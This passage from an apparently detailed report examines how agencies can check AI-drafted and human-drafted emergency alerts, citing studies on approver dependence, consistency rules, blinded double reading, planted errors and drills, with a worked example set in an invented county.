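Naito describes the model as uncalibrated, so its results are illustrations, not forecasts. Some evidence suggests that less time leads to weaker review. In a study Naito cites, patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Volume can also rise quickly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

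The argument applies best to organisations that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and journals. An emergency agency writes its own alerts, and the number it needs depends largely on hazards. It could still be overwhelmed for a day, for example if software drafted separate messages for dozens of zones during a wildfire. People who must approve many requests in a row may also stop paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

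Checking AI drafts can take more time than the drafts save. In one live trial reviewed by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In another, reading and writing times did not change, although clinicians reported feeling less burdened.

#### Letting software choose what people review

An organisation could save time by having people review only the outputs that software flags as doubtful. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much such a rule can depend on technical details. Yorke set up the language model GPT-4o in eight reasonable ways and had it sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. The eight versions were almost equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of questions.

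For each version, Yorke then flagged outputs for human review if the software scored them below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41 per cent. In an office with 1,000 drafts, this rule could give approvers from nine to 410 drafts to read, depending on the version. A high score did not guarantee that an output could safely skip review, because the score was not a measured probability of being correct.

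All eight versions gave the same answer to about 76 per cent of the questions, but for 191 of these, or about one in five, the human coders had chosen a different topic. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but if the versions had made their errors independently, they would almost never have all chosen the same wrong topic. Running a draft past the same model several times is therefore a poor substitute for a second approver.

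### AI in public warnings and forecasts

Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe its use is already widespread. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools to emergency managers, and public communication is among the uses that most interest agencies and start-ups. This interest is understandable, since officials often write warnings in jargon or leave out information the public needs.

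In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias made landfall on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. He wanted to draw local attention to the danger, but the graphic was meteorologically wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, later heard about it from a meteorologist.

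A second emergency manager might easily have approved the graphic, because it did what its maker wanted and the error was in the weather science. As with Denver's sirens, asking a forecaster first would have been the useful check.

The National Weather Service has also published faulty AI output. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho with a map that included invented place names such as "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map. The forecast was a routine social media post, so an error in it was less dangerous than one in an emergency alert.

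Unlike the sting jet, these errors took no expertise in meteorology to find. Anyone who compared the names with an ordinary map could have noticed them. The person who posted the forecast may have looked only at the wind data, because base maps are normally correct. A second reader with the same habit would probably have missed the errors too.

The Weather Service said that staff use AI for public material only occasionally and that it does not prohibit this. It described the correction as quick, though the office deleted the post two days after the Saturday forecast, on the same day that the *Washington Post* asked about it. The agency also promised to evaluate the results of AI carefully and to stop using it where it is ineffective. In its statement, the agency did not mention anyone checking the map before the office posted it. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, said that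 it rigorously tests products before they become operational and that its policy is to label experimental ones. The office had not labelled this map as experimental, which he thought was an oversight.

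## Review procedures that could improve detection

Changing what approvers see and which questions they must answer looks more promising than asking another person to read the same draft. Researchers have tested several such changes in reviews of software documents, X-ray images and mammograms. None of these experiments used public alerts, so an agency can use the results to choose what to try first, but not to predict how many contradictions it would catch.

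| Procedure | Cause of misses it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software applies consistency rules before anyone reads the draft | People skim familiar fields | Recommended only | Programming and false flags |
| The screen shows the exact outgoing message, status and audience | Hidden faults | Recommended only | Changes to the software |
| Approvers record a judgement before seeing another answer | A colleague's or machine's answer steers the checker | Tested in breast screening and laboratories, with mixed results | Time, and a way to settle disagreements |
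| Each approver answers a different question | Approvers miss the same faults | Tested in software inspection, with mixed results | Nobody repeats a check |
| Approvers work from the source, not the draft | The draft is consistent but leaves out or changes a fact | Tested only in part | Time and access to the source |
| Approvers receive individual feedback | People try less hard when they share a task | Tested in laboratories, with one possible drawback | Faults with known answers |
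| The agency plants test errors | Faults are rare | Tested in laboratories, with mixed results; routine at airports | Staff time |

### Rules that software applies first

A consistency rule is a software test that blocks or flags an output whose parts conflict. For example, a rule might prohibit the words "exercise", "drill" or "test" in a message with the status Actual. Software can apply the rule in under a second and does not become less reliable after checking many drafts.

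Rules can also catch problems that no approver would see in the message. According to DHS OIG, Florida authorities tried to send a child abduction alert to 54 counties in June 2017. They did not know that their software could reach only 31 at a time, so 23 counties received nothing. Two approvers could have correctly confirmed all 54 counties and still missed the problem. A rule that compared the number of counties with the software's limit would have stopped the message.

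A rule should block a draft only if the conflict has no innocent explanation. Otherwise it should flag the conflict and let a person decide, although people can learn to dismiss flags. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 and updated their software to show inattentive drivers more prominent alerts. Owners could ignore some of the new safety features, and the American road safety regulator opened another investigation in 2024. A flag should therefore stay until someone changes the draft or records a reason for leaving it unchanged.

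A rule's main weakness is that it catches only what its programmer anticipated. A rule that looks for "evacuate" will miss "leave your homes now". A language model could look for conflicts in meaning instead, but it would need testing first. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT one sound set of chemistry results and five altered versions. When asked simply to evaluate the results, it identified three of the five alterations. It identified the other two only after the user claimed a teaching assistant had found something wrong.

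The model also flagged speculative problems in the sound results. In one altered version, it eventually identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that did not follow from the corrected figure. Six conversations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that an agency should test an AI checker on both sound and faulty drafts, and should not let it rewrite an alert without review.

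### Showing what will go out

Approvers need to see the message the software is about to transmit, not the form in which the officer wrote it. The display should include every length of the text, the status, the expiry time, and a map with the approximate number of people who will receive the alert. This makes some hidden faults visible.

FEMA recommended a preview function in February 2015, but only some vendors updated their software. In 2018, FEMA therefore repeated the recommendation and suggested other functions, including a history of past alerts. An approver who sees that history could notice that a new message lifts a shelter order nobody had issued.

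Whether a message is a test or a live alert should be the most prominent thing the approver sees. According to DHS OIG, 9,564 of the 10,422 alerts (92 per cent) that authorities sent to American radio and television stations between April 2012 and January 2018 were tests. Someone who mostly handles tests will expect the next message to be one too. Hawaii's confirmation prompt did not correct that expectation, because its wording was the same for tests and live alerts. A better prompt would read "LIVE alert to about 400,000 people", and the approver would type in the number.

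The case for a preview is based on logic and past incidents rather than experiments, and people can still overlook a fault in plain view. In the student cockpit experiments, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect on errors. A preview also cannot show a fault that arises after the message leaves the agency's software.

### Recording a judgement first

Approvers who know a colleague's answer may check less carefully. To prevent this, software can hide the first answer until the second person has recorded their own. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a document-review tool that hides the AI's evaluation until the reviewer finishes their own, then shows the two side by side with excerpts from the document. They demonstrated it on one research paper and did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

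Before reading the draft, an approver can read the incident report and write down what happened, where, and what people should do. Any difference between these notes and the draft then needs an explanation.

The largest body of evidence on hiding a colleague's answer comes from breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and can recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analyses data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her if they could see that decision. Hiding it lowered the overall odds of recall by about 8 per cent. The number of cancers found did not clearly change. The estimate was a 3 per cent increase in the odds, with a margin of error from a 3 per cent decrease to a 9 per cent increase.

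*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier work with different results, in which readers who could not see each other's decisions recalled more women and found more cancers. Part of the difference may come from how disagreements were handled. At the English centres, every disagreement went to arbitration, so an independent reader who disagreed with a recall sent the case there, while a second reader who copied the recall did not. Without arbitration, independent readers may produce more recalls.

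This evidence applies only partly to alerts, because the English readers were copying objections, while approvers are more likely to copy a colleague's consent. The Berlin chemical-plant experiment is closer to that situation, since its second inspectors verified far less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings.

An independent second opinion also brings more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers, working independently, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. This raised the number of cancers found by 13 per cent, but took about 7.5 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with 4.8 per cancer for the first readers. An agency should likewise expect objections raised only by the second approver to be mistaken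 more often than the first approver's. It needs a quick way to settle them, such as a call to the commander at the scene.

### A different question for each approver

Software engineers inspect written requirements before anyone builds the program. In perspective-based reading, each inspector examines the document from one person's point of view instead of looking for every kind of problem. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) gives the example of an inspector who takes the role of a tester and works out how to test each requirement. This inspector should notice when a requirement is too vague or contradictory to test.

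One approver could read the alert as the commander and ask, "Is this what I ordered?" The other could read it as a resident receiving it on a phone and ask, "Am I in the area, and what should I do now?" If the alert said both to stay and to leave, the second approver would not know what to do.

Several experiments support perspective-based reading. *On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (Daun, Brings and Weyer, 2017) cites one by Miller and colleagues with 50 trained students. Those who read from a perspective found errors in written requirements more effectively than those who used a checklist. Basili and colleagues found that perspective-based reading had a significant advantage over other techniques among professional developers, and two replications supported this finding.

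Other experiments found no benefit from giving readers more guidance. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), people who inspected code with a checklist did not differ significantly from unguided readers in the faults they found, their effort or their false reports. The paper cites two earlier experiments on requirements with similar results. It also cites an experiment on design documents in which readers using checklists found 70 per cent of defects and those using perspective-based reading found 69 per cent, although checklists took longer.

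The paper gives the lead researcher of that last experiment as Giedre, apparently Giedre Sabaliauskaite. Daun and colleagues list Sabaliauskaite's work among the experiments with favourable findings. If both papers refer to the same experiment, perspective-based reading has less support than the list suggests.

*The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) reports that earlier research found that the reading technique affects both the number and kind of defects people find. Two approvers need to find different faults, so giving them different techniques may help. But if they divide the questions between them, only one approver checks carefully for each fault.

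Suppose each contradiction falls under exactly one approver's question, and both approvers miss the same share of the contradictions assigned to them. The pair then misses that share overall. Two general readers who each miss 40 per cent of contradictions jointly miss 28 per cent if they are highly dependent and 16 per cent if they are independent. Dividing the questions therefore improves detection only if focus lowers each approver's miss rate below 28 per cent for highly dependent approvers, or below 16 per cent for independent ones.

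A fall of that size is plausible, because readers in an earlier experiment overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies in a text until the experimenters asked about them directly, but nobody has measured it for alerts. A sensible compromise is to divide most of the questions between the approvers but ask both whether the emergency is real and whether the message will go out live.

### Starting from the source

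An approver who starts with the draft tends to check the facts that its writer included. If the approver instead goes through the incident report and looks for each important fact in the draft, a missing street or expiry time is obvious.

Daun and colleagues gave students two conflicting versions of the design for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and 34 statements of what its future users wanted. The students decided whether each statement was true of one version, the other, both or neither. They saw the versions as separate diagrams in half of the tasks, and as a single diagram with the conflicts marked in the other half.

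| Display | Conflicts between versions | Correct decisions | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marked diagram | Few | 82% | 38 |
| Separate diagrams | Few | 81% | 68 |
| One marked diagram | Many | 68% | 67 |
| Separate diagrams | Many | 69% | 62 |

Marking the conflicts saved 30 seconds per correct decision when there were few of them, but did not make the students more accurate. Similarly, a screen that marks the differences between an incident report and an alert might save time without raising the detection rate.

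The experiment had no group that worked without the users' statements, so it does not measure the effect of having a source. Its accuracy figures may also be higher than an emergency agency could expect, because an agency cannot exclude hasty approvers as the researchers did. They analysed the answers of 36 of the 41 students, leaving out those who rushed through all four tasks in under five minutes.

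Most of the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed danger signs in the patient's own message even though it was on the screen, so showing approvers the source is not enough. Requiring them to write down the facts before opening the draft would at least make them use the source. The agency would then have to give them the incident log and map, and perhaps a minute to read them.

### Feedback and planted errors

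Expecting individual feedback restored people's effort in the Berlin control-room experiment, but an agency can give such feedback only on drafts whose faults it already knows. Planting errors in drafts provides those known faults and also means that reviewers encounter faults more often.

Airports test security officers with threat image projection. The software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer notices it, and then gives feedback. At many airports, officers who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

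*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the planted threat images. That probably overstates how many real threats they would find, because 51 officers who rated 600 of the images judged about a third to be unrealistic. Some showed an object in an impossible position, and others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

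Planted threats were unrealistic in 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. Planted errors in alerts could also be unrealistic if a trainer invents absurd mistakes, so copying faults from real incidents would help. Even imperfect tests can be useful for comparing people, because officers who found more planted threats also did better in a separate certification test.

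In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 75.6 per cent of the real targets when the researchers added planted ones, compared with 68.0 per cent without them. False alarms did not increase.

However, planting one letter did not help the students find another that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that the students did not inspect significantly more items but looked first at those resembling the targets they had met most often, which may explain the result. An agency that planted only wrong place names might therefore make its approvers quicker to check places but no better at noticing conflicting instructions.

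Feedback may discourage people from reporting rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets. People were no worse at telling targets from other items when targets were rare, but they were much less willing to report one. This reluctance was greater in experiments that gave feedback after every image. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which probably taught people to expect nothing.

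An agency could avoid this by giving approvers feedback on planted faults without congratulating them each time they pass a sound draft. The evidence is indirect, because Caruso and colleagues compared different experiments. Small studies with large effects may also have inflated the overall result. Summaries given after a block of images showed no such effect, but all the data on them came from one publication.

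Planted errors also do not seem able to replace a second reader. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared pairs of volunteers searching simulated mammograms with single volunteers who saw many extra images containing targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of two experiments, the single readers found more targets but raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from those without. Each experiment had only seven pairs and could have missed a modest benefit, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

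*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Neither pairing searchers nor forcing slower responses worked. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but false alarms also rose. Teams that plant errors in drafts should therefore count mistaken objections as well as errors caught.

Planting errors is also more dangerous with alerts than with baggage. If an officer misses a fictional gun, the software reveals it and nobody is hurt, but the public could receive a planted fault that approvers miss in a live alerting system. Planted alerts therefore belong in a system with no connection to the public.

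### One alert through the redesigned process

Suppose a tank leaks chemicals at a rail yard in Eastbank, a district of the invented Calder County. The fire commander orders Eastbank's 20,000 residents to shelter in place until 6 p.m. A duty officer, in a hurry, adapts a message saved from a drill:

- Status: Actual
- Headline: "Exercise: chemical leak in Eastbank"
- Text: "Chemical leak at Eastbank rail yard. Evacuate now. Shelter in place until 6 p.m."
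- Area: all of Calder County, with 400,000 residents

The software applies its rules first. It blocks the draft because the status is Actual and the headline contains "exercise". It also blocks the two instructions because they are opposites and the message has only one area. Finally, it looks up the boundary of Eastbank, the district named in the text, and flags that the chosen area contains 20 times as many people.

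The software cannot determine which half of each conflict is wrong. The officer confirms with the dispatcher that the leak is real and deletes "Exercise". The officer then reduces the area to Eastbank but, misremembering the order, deletes "Shelter in place until 6 p.m." and keeps "Evacuate now". The alert is now consistent and passes every rule, but it would send 20,000 people outdoors into the chemicals.

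Two approvers receive the draft alert at the same time. Before opening it, the first reads the commander's report and writes "real leak, Eastbank, shelter until 6". The software shows this note beside the draft, and the approver sees that the instruction is wrong. The second approver checks the outgoing message, its live status, its map and the list of earlier alerts. These all agree, so the second approver would have approved the alert. Another general reader of the draft would probably have approved it too.

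The officer corrects the instruction and restores the time. The software applies its rules again, and both approvers confirm the final text, in case the correction introduced a new contradiction.

| Conflict | What software can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Status "Actual" and headline "exercise" | Block the draft | Find out whether the emergency is real |
| "Evacuate" and "shelter in place" for one area | Block the draft | Find out what the commander ordered |
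| Whole county and one named district | Flag the area | Decide whether people elsewhere need the alert |
| "Evacuate now" and the commander's order to shelter | Nothing, if the order is only in a written or spoken report | Compare the alert with the report |
| The commander's report and the real danger | Nothing | Ask someone with other information |
| The area on the screen and the area that receives the alert | Compare the screen with the outgoing record | Watch a phone outside the area after release |

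The last two kinds of fault could still get through. If the commander misjudged the wind, the people who need shelter may live in the next district, and every document will name the same wrong district. A reading from another monitoring station might reveal the error. A transmission fault could also send the alert to the whole county, as apparently happened in Los Angeles. A phone in an office far from Eastbank would then sound, too late to stop the alert but in time to start a correction.

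### Checks that delay urgent warnings

The strongest argument against all these checks is that people can die while officials review an alert. Each check delays every alert but helps only with the few that are faulty.

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 20 contradictions, an approver who misses 40 per cent lets 8 through. If a second approver spends three minutes on each message, that adds 3,000 minutes of delay. If the two approvers are independent, the second catches 4.8 of the 8 contradictions, or one for every 625 minutes of delay. If they are highly dependent, the second catches 2.4, or one for every 1,250 minutes.

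The harm done by delaying an alert depends on the hazard, so an agency should match its checks to the urgency. It could require both approvals when people have an hour to act, and only the software's rules and one approver when they must act immediately. Staff under pressure may label too many alerts as immediate, so the agency should review every use of the shorter route.

Using fewer approvers, each checking for something different, can save time without giving up much protection. If each approver takes three minutes, three general approvers working in sequence delay a message by nine minutes, while two approvers answering different questions in parallel delay it by three. If those two disagree and need another two minutes to settle it, the delay is five minutes. Consistency rules add almost no delay unless they find a problem.

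Approving templates in advance lets several people spend an hour on the wording before an emergency. During the emergency, approvers only have to check the choice of template, the filled-in blanks and the settings. Staff can still choose the wrong template or system, which is how pre-scripted messages went out by mistake in Hawaii and Ontario.

Templates for rare emergencies also need regular practice and review. DHS OIG counted only 45 immediate evacuation alerts and 14 shelter-in-place alerts to American phones between April 2012 and January 2018. By the end of that period, 1,030 authorities could use the alert system, so many officers will first use such a template in a real emergency.

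A correction prepared in advance helps when reviewers miss an error. Hawaii's agency sought FEMA's advice on which message type to use, although it did not need permission. Its first call, 19 minutes after the alert, went unanswered. If the correction's message type had already been chosen, the agency would have had no reason to call.

The software also has to let staff correct a mistake. When Monterey Park and the state of Georgia sent their faulty alerts, neither had software that could cancel a message. But a mistaken correction could be worse than a mistaken alert, because it would tell people in real danger that they were safe. Someone should still confirm with the source that there is no danger before staff send a correction.

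Issuing a correction does not delay the original warning, so every agency can do it. However, it is a poor substitute for checking when the first message causes immediate harm, for instance by sending people towards a chemical leak. No trials have compared templates, corrections and fewer approvals, so these judgements are based on the incidents and on arithmetic.

### Measuring detection and delay in drills

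An agency can measure its own detection rate by having approvers review drafts with known faults. The training system used for this should have no network route to the live one. It needs separate logins, its own templates and a few test phones that can receive messages only from that system. Setting the drafts in an invented place, such as "Calder County", gives further protection, because a leaked message would not send anyone out of their home. However, approvers won't know the invented county's map, so they may miss more wrong places than they would at work.

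The test drafts should come in pairs, as in Lavinda's chemistry test, with one sound version and one that differs in a single fact. Each approver should see only one version, because comparing the two would reveal the fault. The sound versions measure false stops. The faulty versions should cover conflicts within the text and with the settings, the source and an earlier alert. Some should also make the test phones display something different from the approval screen, to measure hidden faults.

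For each draft, the agency should record:

- whether each approver objected, before they discussed it
- whether the objection identified the actual fault
- whether the corrected message was right
- the time when the draft was ready, when each approver opened it and answered, and when the message reached the test phones

Recording the answers separately makes it possible to estimate dependence. Suppose two approvers each review the same 60 faulty drafts. The first misses 20 and the second misses 18, or 30 per cent, and 11 of those misses are on the same drafts. The second therefore missed 11 of the first approver's 20, or 55 per cent. Using the earlier formula:

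*a* = (0.55 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.36

The two approvers missed the same 11 of 60 faults, or 18 per cent, whereas two independent approvers would both have missed 10 per cent. This result falls between moderate and high dependence. If most of the shared misses involved the settings, the agency would know which part of the screen or which question to change.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many faults approvers catch. If they catch 40 of 50 planted faults, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. Narrowing that range to about five points either side would take about 250 faults. A small agency could pool its results with those of neighbouring agencies if they all used the same drafts and procedure.

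It is difficult to choose what share of the drafts should contain a fault. If half do, the test is quick, but approvers will search harder than they do at work. If one in 20 does, the test is more realistic, but 50 faults require 1,000 drafts. Running a short session with many faults and spreading a few others through the year would show how much detection falls when faults are rare. Even the detection rate for rare faults is likely to be too high, because approvers will still know that they are in a drill.

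The same system can compare the old procedure with a new one. The agency should assign drafts to the two at random, because a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the new procedure from the effect of reviewers' practice. The agency would need roughly 80 faulty drafts under each procedure to reliably detect an increase from 60 to 80 per cent in the share of faulty drafts caught.

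The agency should measure delay as carefully as detection. It should report how long the slowest tenth of alerts took as well as the typical time, because an average can obscure long waits for an approver who did not answer the phone. Some drills should take place at night, at shift changes and while the officers are handling other calls.
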